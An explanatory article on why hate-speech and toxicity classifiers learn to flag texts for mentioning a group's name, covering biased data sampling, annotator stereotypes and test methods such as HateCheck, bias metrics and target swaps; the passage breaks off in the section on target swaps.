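# Shortcut learning from group names in hate-speech and toxicity classifiers

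## What do these classifiers decide, and what is the shortcut?

Hate-speech and toxicity classifiers are programs that decide whether a text is hateful, abusive or otherwise harmful. Platforms and news publishers use them to moderate comments, and researchers use them to measure abuse across millions of posts. Since 2018, researchers have documented a fault in many of these classifiers. A classifier with this fault is more likely to flag a text that contains the name of a frequently attacked group, whatever the text says about that group. This reliance on the name is the name shortcut. The person or group that a text is about is its target.

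Consider three comments, in which [RELIGIOUS GROUP] stands for a minority that attracts a lot of abuse online.

| Comment | What it says about the target | Verdict of a rule that uses only the name |
|---|---|---|
| "Two [RELIGIOUS GROUP] families moved into our street." | Nothing hostile | Hateful (wrong) |
| "[RELIGIOUS GROUP] are a pest." | Likens people to vermin | Hateful (right) |
| "Pensioners are a pest." | Likens people to vermin | Harmless (wrong) |

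The classifier flags the first comment, which is harmless (a false positive), and misses the third, which is dehumanising (a false negative). It classifies the second comment correctly, but the word "pest" plays no part in the result. Anyone who checked only comments like this would conclude that the classifier works.

The table includes pensioners because few datasets cover hatred of old people. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (Yu, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 492 datasets of hateful communication from papers published up to March 2022. Race was an explicit target in 38% of them, gender in 35% and religion in 32%, while age, disability and social class were rare.

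Real classifiers are less crude than the rule in the table, but some have come close to it. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested four systems on 3,728 short sentences written to have clear right answers. One system, built on the language model BERT, caught 91.4% of the explicitly dehumanising sentences but left only 20.6% of the neutral ones, such as "I live with two [IDENTITY]", unflagged. A second BERT model, trained on different tweets, was right on 73.6% of the sentences about Muslims but only 37.1% of the same sentences about disabled people. Most of those sentences were hateful, so the low figure largely reflects missed attacks.

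The identical wording matters for that comparison because gaps between groups can come from the choice of test sentences. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that one recent language model's gap shrank a good deal once the sentences matched. The fault also varied between systems. Perspective API, a commercial service, got 84.1% of the neutral sentences right in December 2020. SiftNinja, another commercial product, got all of them right, but only because it flagged hardly anything; it caught 10% of the explicit dehumanisation.

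### From labelled examples to a decision

To build a classifier, people first read posts and label them. The first of the two BERT models learned from 24,783 tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, offensive or neither. Röttger and colleagues merged the last two labels into "non-hateful", which left 5.8% of the tweets labelled hateful. The second model learned from 99,996 tweets, 5.0% of them hateful.

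A few thousand hateful tweets are far too few to teach a program English, so developers start from a pretrained language model. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned from a large body of ordinary text by predicting words that its developers had hidden. It converts a text into a list of numbers, $h$, that depends on the words and on how they stand together. Developers then add a small output layer, which turns $h$ into a score between 0 and 1:

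$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and the function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning then adjusts $w$, $b$ and usually BERT's internal weights to reduce a penalty on the labelled examples. The penalty is $-\log p$ for a text that the annotators called hateful and $-\log(1-p)$ for any other, so it grows as the score moves away from the label. Because hateful tweets were scarce, Röttger and colleagues penalised errors on them more heavily.

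This procedure doesn't specify which words should count. If a group's name helps predict the label, fine-tuning strengthens the connection between the two, by an amount that depends on how often the name appears in hateful examples. BERT can represent the rest of the sentence, but once the name predicts the label well, using the other words reduces the penalty only slightly.

In the last step, the classifier flags every text whose score exceeds a threshold. Röttger and colleagues set it at 0.5 for Perspective API. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a survey of 241 papers that use or study the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report that other researchers have used 0.7 and that many never state their threshold. They also point out that such a score does not measure how severe a comment is or how many people would object to it.

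Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives and more false negatives, but it cannot fix the name shortcut. Suppose the comment about the new neighbours scores 0.8 and the one about pensioners scores 0.3. No threshold will flag the second and let the first through, because the scores are in the wrong order.

### Toxicity, hate speech and dehumanisation

What the classifier decides depends on what the annotators were looking for, and there are three different things they might have been looking for.

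Toxicity is the broadest category these classifiers detect. The standard definition comes from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API. Perspective API's *How it Works* describes a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. A comment can meet this definition without involving any group, as a bad-tempered reply about a recipe might. Hartmann and colleagues doubt that toxic comments drive people away, citing an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. They also found that Jigsaw's instructions let annotators apply the label for rudeness alone. The definition has still been applied very widely, since Perspective API handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement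 and Transition Period*.

Hate speech is narrower, and its definition depends partly on who the target is. Röttger and colleagues define it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Their list of protected characteristics includes race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not occupation, so their test suite counts "Artists are parasites to our society" as non-hateful. *Explain the Flag* (2026) uses a longer list that includes occupation, political affiliation and addiction, and by that list the same sentence would be hate speech.

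The definition of hate speech depends on the target, so a classifier that ignored the target could not apply it. A group's name is therefore legitimate evidence of whom a text targets. The classifier makes a mistake when it also uses the name to decide whether the text abuses anyone.

Dehumanisation means describing people as less than fully human, so whether a text is dehumanising depends on what it says about them. Calling artists parasites dehumanises them whether or not any law protects artists. In principle, then, replacing one group's name with another's should not change the classification, although researchers dispute some cases.

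Most computational work draws on the psychological account in Haslam's *Dehumanization* (2006), which separates two forms. The animalistic form denies people what supposedly sets humans apart from animals, such as reason, self-control and moral sense, and tends to come with disgust. The mechanistic form denies them warmth, emotion and a will of their own, as if they were objects or machines, and tends to come with indifference. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) links dehumanisation to violence, treating it as one of several ways in which people switch off the self-reproach that normally restrains them from cruelty. It cites experiments in which otherwise considerate people, given the power to punish, treated dehumanised individuals much more harshly than others.

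A classifier needs something more concrete to look for. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, picked out four components that leave traces in wording:

- negative evaluation, an extremely unfavourable judgement of the target;
- denial of agency, which treats the target as unable to feel, think or act for itself;
- moral disgust;
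- comparison with something non-human, in their case vermin.

Mendelsohn and colleagues measured the first of these in two ways, because a program can easily confuse the tone of a passage with the writer's attitude to the target. The simpler method averages the pleasantness of all the words in a paragraph, using a list of 20,000 words that people had rated. But the words in "A violently attacked B" are unpleasant even though the writer may well sympathise with B. The second method therefore uses a lexicon of 900 verbs that records what each verb implies about its subject and object. For "attack", the writer's implied attitude is −0.6 towards the attacker and +0.23 towards the victim.

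Engelmann, Trolle and Hardmeier (2024), in *A Dataset for the Detection of Dehumanizing Language*, turned the components into instructions for annotators. They widened vermin to animals in general, added objectification, and counted a text as dehumanising if it showed any one of the five. So a plain statement of hatred for a religious group counts as dehumanising because it is negative evaluation, even if it doesn't suggest that the group's members are less than human. This fits poorly with Haslam's view that people can dehumanise others without extreme dislike. The categories were also hard to apply. Two annotators labelled 918 passages with agreement of about 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A BERT variant fine-tuned on most of those passages reached an F1 score of 0.59. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that were dehumanising with the share of dehumanising texts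 that were flagged; 1 is perfect.) Engelmann and colleagues attributed the low score to the small amount of data and the uneven mix of categories.

The more recent *Beyond the Explicit* (Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to Haslam and divides both the animalistic and the mechanistic form into explicit and implicit versions. One of its templates for the implicit animalistic kind is "[TARGETS] are childish in their decision making". It contains no slur and no animal, and a toxicity classifier tuned to insults and profanity could easily miss it. Assenmacher and colleagues also note that calling someone strong like a lion compares them to an animal but is a compliment. A classifier can't judge either sentence from a single word, whether that word is an animal or the name of a group.

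### A rule that passes the test

The name shortcut is one case of a wider pattern. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data resembling the training data but fails when the data change in a systematic way. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons on pictures where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns the positions. It does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing once the shapes move to other corners.

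The same failure arises naturally in image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. Cows usually stand on grass, and a classifier that has learned to associate "cow" with grass can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. The language model BERT also used a shortcut, beating chance on a test of argument comprehension by picking up on the word "not". *UNMASK* (2026) still found shortcuts in BERT and a close relative, RoBERTa, on a task where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Both relied on how many words the two sentences shared. Removing the overlap lowered the probability they gave to "follows" by about 15 percentage points.

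A shortcut differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Developers catch overfitting by shuffling the labelled texts, training on most of them and testing on a held-out set. Röttger and colleagues used 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for the final test. But shuffling gives all three portions the same make-up, including any link between names and labels.

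Some invented figures show the consequence. Suppose that 80 of every 100 collected texts that name a certain group are hateful. After a random split the same is true, give or take chance, of the test portion. A rule that flags every text with the name in it will then be right on about 80% of them, since on those texts

$$\text{accuracy of the name rule} = P(\text{hateful} \mid \text{name}).$$

If the same classifier is used on a forum where the group's own members chat, and 5 of every 100 texts there that name the group are hateful, its accuracy on those texts drops to 5%, because it still labels all of them hateful.

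The held-out test score includes the 20 mistakes in every 100, but because it is an average, it doesn't distinguish them from the ordinary errors of an imperfect classifier. The BERT model that failed on four out of five neutral mentions had a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the hateful and non-hateful classes) of 70.8 out of 100 on its held-out tweets, and models of its kind were then close to the best available. False negatives can affect the score even less. If the collected texts contain no attacks on pensioners, neither does the test portion, and a classifier that would miss every such attack gets the same score as if it would catch them.

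Collecting more text in the same way does not solve this, since very large datasets still contain shortcuts, as Geirhos and colleagues observe. A test can expose a shortcut by breaking the link it depends on, as the neutral sentences in *HateCheck* do for group names. Röttger and colleagues caution that a bad score on hand-written sentences shows that something is wrong but gives only indirect evidence of the cause, which might be the training data or the model's inability to handle the language. However, their two BERT models had the same architecture and failed on different groups. The first did worst on sentences about women and the second on sentences about disabled people, which suggests that the cause lies in the tweets they were trained on.

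## Why does the training data teach a model that a group's name signals hate?

Hateful text is rare, and much of the name shortcut comes from how researchers work around that rarity. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. At the average rate, a team would have to read about 143,000 tweets to find 1,000 hateful ones, and Tonneau and colleagues had three people read each tweet. Most dataset builders instead look in places where hate is more common.

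### Searching where the hate is

*Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compared six widely cited English datasets, none of which was a plain random sample. The builders of three started with a random sample and then raised the share of abuse, for example by adding comments from users Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. The builders of the other three chose the topics themselves, for example by searching Twitter for certain words or picking Facebook pages that tend to attract abuse.

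Choosing topics this way turns harmless words into predictors of abuse. One of the three datasets, published by Waseem and Hovy in 2016, contains many tweets about whether women should commentate on football. The words most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset include "commentator", "football" and "sport". Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although a manual check found at most 5% were.

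Group names can pick up the same association. In another of the three datasets, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of one religious group occurred in abusive posts. *Implicitly Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder, 2021) examined a collection of 45,318 posts that combined older datasets with posts from a white-supremacist forum and from Reddit pages devoted to abusive jokes. In that collection, 67% of the posts that mentioned women were abusive, compared with 75% for gay people, 88% for Muslims and 94% for Jews. Deleting the names would not fully solve the problem, because other words in a post often reveal which group it is about.

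Even a mostly harmless source can produce this effect. Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, used a set of 10,703 posts from the same white-supremacist forum, of which only 11% were toxic. A group's name becomes a clue to hate when posts that mention it are hateful more often than posts that don't. If forum members chat harmlessly about their families and mention [GROUP] mainly to deride it, the name is a strong clue even though nine posts in ten are harmless. Zhao and colleagues trained BERT on this dataset and three others. The model flagged harmless comments, including "men and women are segregated in mosques" and one from a gay man inviting people to chat.

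Searching for hostile words also leaves some kinds of hate out of the data. A dataset made only of tweets with known hate words cannot contain any hateful tweet without one, as *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out. Even a dataset that combined keyword search with random sampling had only about 10 hateful tweets without a hate word for every 100 with one. Some targets are missing too. Political groups were among the most common targets in Tonneau and colleagues' random sample, and accounted for 66% of the hateful tweets in German, but academic datasets emphasise other groups. Tonneau and colleagues name this mismatch as one reason classifiers do so much worse on ordinary tweets than on those datasets.

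It is open to dispute how much of this is due to the search terms. The six datasets came from different platforms, so Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, drew random and topic-based samples from the same pool of comments. On Wikipedia, the topic-based samples contained less abuse than the random ones (6.2% against 9.5%), while in a second pool they contained slightly more (9.3% against 8.1%). Across the six original datasets, the share of abusive comments ranged from 9.6% to 58.1%. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method. They did not count group names, so they did not test the name shortcut, but their result suggests that the choice of forum may contribute as much to it as the choice of keywords.

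Collectors can also search by grammar. In 2022, Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer built a dataset of tweets in which a group's name is the subject of a negative verb, as in "[GROUP] bungle everything". Every tweet names a group, whether it is hateful (57%) or not (43%), so a group's name alone no longer separates the two classes. But nearly all the sentences have the same structure. Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, trained three simple, non-neural classifiers on this dataset. Their macro F1 was 71 to 74 on held-out tweets, but only 51 to 59 on tweets with more varied grammar.

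Unfamiliar groups explain only part of that drop. On the varied tweets about groups that the training data had covered, the scores were still only 52 to 65. Adding a fifth of the varied tweets to the training data raised the scores on the rest to between 65 and 71. Parent and colleagues blame the low scores on the single sentence pattern. But the two datasets also had different annotators and guidelines, and the added tweets would have helped with those differences too.

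### From counts to errors

The most direct evidence that lopsided counts cause the name shortcut comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018). The researchers, who worked at Jigsaw, investigated why their own classifier had given a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". Its training data consisted of 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The researchers listed 51 identity terms and compared each term's frequency in toxic comments with its frequency in all comments.

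| Identity term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied chance that a comment containing it is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

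The last column is the first share multiplied by 9.6% (the proportion of toxic comments in the team's test set) and divided by the second share. The association varies widely between terms and is absent for some.

A rounded version of the first row shows what a classifier can learn from such counts. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 comments are toxic, and that a group's name occurs in 30 toxic comments and 20 harmless ones. Then

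$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{name}) = \frac{30}{30 + 20} = 60\%,$$

against a base rate of 10%. Classifiers add up evidence in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is the number that the function $\sigma$ turns into a score. The base rate corresponds to $\ln(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$ and the rate for comments with the name to $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$. The name therefore shifts the log-odds by about 2.6, which means that it multiplies the odds of toxicity by 13.5.

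A classifier with no other clue would give the name a weight of about 2.6 and score every comment containing it at 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it would flag all 50 of those comments, 30 correctly and 20 incorrectly. The 20 false positives are only 0.2% of the dataset, and the correct flags outnumber them, so the rule is an improvement by the usual measures.

One repair is to add 250 harmless comments that contain the name. The name would then occur in 270 harmless comments and 30 toxic ones, so the chance of toxicity given the name would be 10%, the same as the base rate.

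Dixon and colleagues did this for the identity terms with the most lopsided counts. They took 4,620 passages containing the terms from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless; a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. Toxic comments tend to be short, so the team balanced the counts separately for each range of lengths. As a control, they made another training set with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained the same kind of neural network ten times on each version of the data.

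To test the networks, they made 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a [IDENTITY] person, ask me anything". For each term they calculated the gap between its false positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. They did the same for false negatives. A network that treated all the terms alike would get zero on both totals. The last column below gives the chance that a toxic comment from Wikipedia scores higher than a harmless one.

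| Training data | Differences in false positives | Differences in false negatives | Ranking of ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 74.1 | 36.7 | 0.960 |
| Plus 4,620 random passages | 77.7 | 36.9 | 0.957 |
| Plus 4,620 passages with identity terms | 52.9 | 30.7 | 0.959 |

Adding less than 4% more text reduced the differences in false positives by 29%, with almost no loss on ordinary comments.

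This is stronger evidence than the counts alone, because a term that is common in toxic comments may have other properties that cause errors. "Gay", for example, is also used as an insult. Here the team changed the counts but kept the original comments, their labels and the network's design. The random passages rule out the explanation that any extra text, or any encyclopaedic prose, would have had the same effect. Length may also have contributed, since Dixon and colleagues describe matching it only for the passages with identity terms. Most of the differences remained after the repair, so either the counts they corrected were not the whole cause or the correction was incomplete.

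Pretraining may explain part of the rest. The networks in this experiment predate BERT. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the pretrained model RoBERTa on the same Wikipedia comments. The share of toxic comments among those mentioning an identity term explained the model's false positives for that term better than RoBERTa's existing negative associations did. Yet when they removed every comment with an identity term from the fine-tuning data, the pattern of errors across terms hardly changed (a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern). In a version of the model without pretraining, the same removal left almost no correlation with the original pattern (0.09).

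RoBERTa had evidently learned some of the association from the web text it was pretrained on. This is consistent with the findings of Dixon and colleagues, who added harmless mentions rather than removing mentions. When a name is removed from the fine-tuning data, the classifier gets no examples that would change what it already associates with that name.

### Why the name wins over the context

In the worked example, context would predict toxicity better than the name, because it separates the 30 toxic comments from the 20 harmless ones. Dixon and colleagues note that their networks could use context, but with so few harmless mentions in the data, the networks had "no error signal" that would force them to use it.

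A simplified classifier with one weight per word shows how this happens. Suppose that at the start it gives every comment a score of 0.1. In each round of training, a toxic comment pushes the weights of its words up by an amount proportional to its error, 0.9, and a harmless comment pushes them down in proportion to 0.1. The total push on the name is

$$30 \times 0.9 - 20 \times 0.1 = 25.$$

Now suppose that two of the 30 toxic comments call the group a pest and that the word occurs nowhere else. The push on "pest" is $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$. Every comment containing "pest" is toxic, compared with only 60% of those containing the name, but the name's weight grows about 14 times as fast. Once the name alone has raised the scores to 0.6, the error on each toxic comment falls to 0.4 and the push on "pest" falls to 0.8. The other 28 toxic comments may compare the group to a disease, a flood or a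 broken machine, each in its own words, and the weights on those words would grow slowly for the same reasons.

A pretrained model narrows this gap because it represents "pest" and "vermin" as similar, so it can learn about both from examples of either. A classifier as simple as this one would close the gap for "pest" with enough training, but experiments with artificial data suggest that deeper networks may not.

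Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). They generated data with two features, one of which gave the right label 90% of the time. The other was less reliable, but they amplified it to make it easier to detect. With enough amplification, networks relied too heavily on the less reliable feature, for instance when it was right 85% of the time and amplified 64-fold. Linear models had little of this bias, but a single hidden layer was enough to produce it, and more layers made it worse. An image classifier did the same when the less reliable feature was the colour of a larger object.

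None of these experiments used text, so applying their results to group names is an inference. It is plausible because a name is a single word that recurs in the same form, while hostility towards the group takes many forms and often depends on several words together. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that availability, by its own measure, also rises with the correlation between the shortcut and the true label. If that holds for text, collecting data from hostile sources makes the name both more predictive and easier to learn.

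### Labels that depend on the group

A biased sample teaches a model the name shortcut even if every label is correct. Annotators' own views of a group can distort the labels, and this can happen in a balanced sample too.

Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, separated the two causes by having every participant label the same posts. They chose 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven for each of eight groups, on which earlier annotators had disagreed. A balanced panel of 857 American adults rated a typical member of each group for warmth and competence on an eight-point scale, then labelled the posts. For each extra point of competence that participants gave a group, they labelled 3% more of the posts about it as hateful, and their odds of disagreeing with other participants fell by about a quarter. Warmth ratings made no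 significant difference.

These annotators were less likely to see hate when the target was a group they thought incompetent. Such labels weaken the link between the group's name and hate, and lead to false negatives. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a similar 2022 finding by Sap and colleagues that annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

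The worked example shows how much labels can matter, even when the comments stay the same. If annotators miss 15 of the 30 toxic comments that name the group, the chance that a comment naming the group is labeled toxic falls from 60% to 30%, and the shift in log-odds falls from 2.6 to about 1.4. If they instead label 10 of the 20 harmless comments that name the group as toxic, the chance rises to 80% and the shift to about 3.6.

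Davani and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a full-sized dataset. They analysed 27,665 Gab posts labelled by 18 trained annotators, and estimated how competent each group is stereotyped to be from how closely its name was associated with words for competence in Wikipedia text. Posts about groups stereotyped as less competent were more likely to be labelled hateful. Davani and colleagues offer two possible explanations, but the data are not enough to distinguish between them. Training may have made the annotators, who were mostly young and liberal, more alert to attacks on these groups, or Gab users may write more hateful posts about them.

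Classifiers trained on these posts reproduced the pattern. Davani and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and an older type of classifier 100 times each on random portions of the data. All three produced more false positives for groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. BERT flagged every harmless post that mentioned bisexual people but hardly any that mentioned Buddhists, although some of the group terms occurred in very few posts. RoBERTa missed more attacks on groups stereotyped as competent, while the other two classifiers missed fewer.

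Only the first of these studies isolates the annotators' influence, and the effect it found would not make a classifier flag harmless mentions of groups that people look down on. The evidence that sampling causes that error is stronger, because Dixon and colleagues reduced the error by changing the counts alone. The two causes need different fixes. Adding harmless comments corrects a lopsided sample only if they are labelled correctly, and annotators who misjudge comments about a group will misjudge the new ones too. Dixon and colleagues avoided this problem by using text from encyclopaedia articles, which they could assume was harmless without asking annotators to label each passage.

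## How can researchers tell that a model is reading the name and not the context?

When a classifier flags a harmless comment about [GROUP], the name is only one possible cause. The comment might also be angry, quote an insult or discuss a subject that attracts abuse. To show that the name is responsible, researchers have to keep the rest of the text the same. The most widely used metrics barely do this, because they compare comments that mention a group with comments that don't. More precise tests change only the name in a sentence, or interfere with the parts of the network that process the name.

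### Comparing comments that mention a group with the rest

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) uses metrics based on AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, and guessing would give 0.5. AUC does not depend on the threshold for labeling a comment toxic. To find out how a classifier treats one group, the researchers split the test comments into those that mention the group (the subgroup) and those that don't (the background), then calculate AUC on three combinations of toxic and harmless comments from the two sets.

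| Metric | Harmless comments used | Toxic comments used | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | The classifier cannot separate toxic from harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Mention the group | Don't mention it | False positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Don't mention the group | Mention it | False negatives for the group |

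"Positive" here means toxic. If $s(x)$ is the classifier's score for comment $x$, then

$$\text{BPSN AUC} = P\big(s(x) < s(y)\big),$$

where $x$ is a random harmless comment that mentions the group and $y$ is a random toxic comment that doesn't.

Suppose that two harmless comments with the name score 0.7 and 0.4, and two toxic comments without it score 0.6 and 0.9. The harmless comment at 0.4 scores below both toxic ones. The harmless comment at 0.7 scores below the toxic one at 0.9 but above the one at 0.6, so no threshold can classify both 0.7 and 0.6 correctly. Three of the four harmless-toxic pairs are in the right order, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75.

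If the example also includes two toxic comments with the name, scored 0.8 and 0.95, and two harmless ones without it, scored 0.1 and 0.3, subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1. This pattern is expected when the name raises the score of every comment that contains it, but the classifier still uses context to rank those comments. A classifier that used only the name would give them all the same score, and its subgroup AUC would be 0.5.

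Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw compared the first and sixth versions of Perspective API's toxicity classifier. Between those versions, Jigsaw had added harmless training texts containing certain identity terms, the repair that Dixon and colleagues had tested. On the template sentences from Dixon's study, BPSN AUC changed as follows.

| Identity term | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
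| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The first version of the classifier scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" higher than a toxic sentence without the word in 57% of pairs. Yet subgroup AUC for all four terms was already 0.98 or higher. The classifier almost always ranked hostile sentences containing "homosexual" above friendly ones, but it scored both too high.

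The repair was less complete than it looks in the table. Another metric, the average equality gap, compares the scores of harmless sentences that mention a group with those of harmless sentences that don't. It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means that neither kind tends to score higher. For "gay" it fell only from 0.48 to 0.47, so harmless sentences with the word still outscored other harmless sentences in 97% of pairs. The extra data had lowered the scores of harmless sentences with "gay" only enough to put most of them below the toxic sentences.

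Borkan and colleagues also had people label 1.8 million real comments for toxicity and 450,000 of them for the groups they mentioned. The differences between groups were larger in these comments than in the templates. On comments shorter than 100 characters, the sixth version of Jigsaw's classifier did better than the earlier one for most groups, but not for Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless texts. The two versions differed much less across comments of all lengths. Jigsaw had added mostly short comments to the training data, so the improvement appeared roughly where the data had changed.

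These metrics don't isolate the effect of the name, because comments that mention a group also differ from other comments in topic, style and vocabulary, as Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) point out in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*. Harmless comments about gay people may discuss sex or quote insults more often than harmless comments about cycling, and either could raise their scores. The metrics can also miss a fault, since they all look normal if a classifier's scores for a group are more erratic than usual but have the same average and never cross into the wrong class.

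Nobody will be able to repeat these measurements on Perspective API after it closes at the end of December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February and is not directly helping users move to a replacement.

### Pairing hateful sentences with harmless ones

Researchers can control the context by writing the test sentences themselves. Röttger and colleagues built *HateCheck* from 18 kinds of hateful sentence and 11 kinds of harmless one, and wrote each harmless sentence as a close contrast to a hateful one. For example, "I love [IDENTITY]" contrasts with "I hate [IDENTITY]". A classifier that uses only the name would label both sentences the same way, so it must get one wrong.

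They chose the 29 kinds after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people who work for organisations that deal with online hate. They made most of the sentences by filling templates with the names of seven groups in turn. Five annotators labelled every sentence, with agreement of 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the team dropped the templates that caused disagreement.

The table gives the percentage of sentences that three of the systems classified correctly in 2020.

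| Kind of sentence | Example | BERT trained on 24,783 tweets | BERT trained on 99,996 tweets | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred | "I hate [IDENTITY]" | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
| Praise | "I love [IDENTITY]" | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| Negated hate | "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Objection to hate | "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting" | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 |
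| Abuse of non-protected groups | "Artists are parasites to our society" | 35.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 |

The BERT model trained on fewer tweets flagged nearly four in five sentences of praise and about the same proportion of neutral mentions. Neither kind of sentence contains hostile words, so the group name is the most likely trigger.

Group names explain Perspective API's results less completely. It classified 84.1% of the neutral mentions correctly but only 54.0% of the praise, and a classifier that used only the name would treat the two alike. It failed on almost all the negated hate, but those sentences contain both a name and a word such as "die", and either could have caused the failure. It also flagged over a third of the sentences abusing artists, capitalists and other non-protected groups, so hostile words could trigger it without the name of a protected group.

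A test for the name shortcut has to report missed hateful sentences and wrongly flagged harmless ones separately, because overall accuracy for each group can hide the shortcut. If a group's name raises every score, the classifier catches more of the hateful sentences but wrongly flags more of the harmless ones, and these gains and losses can cancel out in the combined figure. Perspective API's accuracy on the template sentences, which include both kinds, was between 79.6% and 80.8% for all seven groups, but these similar figures don't show that it treated the groups equally.

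Röttger and colleagues also warn that a good result rules out only the weakness that the test was written to find. Their test sentences average under nine words, and all were in English until *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended most of the tests to ten other languages.

Templates also use the same wording for every group, although people attack different groups in different ways. For *GPT-HATECHECK*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) asked the language model GPT-3.5 to write 40 sentences for each combination of group and test, except in the misspelling tests. A second language model checked whether each sentence suited its test, and 4,731 of 5,874 passed. Human annotators then judged the passing sentences that were about transgender people or involved no protected group, and agreed with the intended label for 93% of them.

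Jin and colleagues tested HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on posts from banned Reddit communities, on both sets of sentences. HateBERT had correctly classified over 90% of *HateCheck*'s sentences for most of the plainest kinds of hate, but it did worse on the new ones. It missed a sentence describing women as objects for men's pleasure, which is dehumanising but contains no slur. Its average score for hateful sentences was 0.91 on the old set and 0.77 on the new one, and its average for harmless sentences fell from 0.63 to 0.36. Both sets cover the same seven groups, so most of that difference must come from the other words. HateBERT was using more of the sentence than the group name, but partly by relying on another shortcut, openly abusive vocabulary.

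The new sentences are more realistic but make it harder to isolate the effect of the name. A sentence about immigrants may mention crime while a sentence about disabled people mentions dependence, so a gap between the two groups could now come from the name or from the rest of the sentence.

### Changing only the name

In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin and colleagues used a target swap to isolate the effect of the group name. They selected 333 *HateCheck* templates that contained no slurs and worked for all seven groups, then filled in each group's name to produce 2,331 sentences. The seven versions of each template differ only in the name, so any difference in their scores is due to the name.

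For each sentence they subtracted the median score of its set, then averaged the results for each group:

$$b_g = \frac{1}{333}\sum_{t}\left(s_{t,g} - \operatorname{median}_{g'}\, s_{t,g'}\right)$$

Here $s_{t,g}$ is the score for template $t$ with group $g$ inserted. If "I hate [IDENTITY]" scores 0.80 with "Muslims" and the median score of the template's seven versions is 0.70, that template contributes 0.10 to the total for Muslims. A classifier that ignored the name would have $b_g = 0$ for every group.

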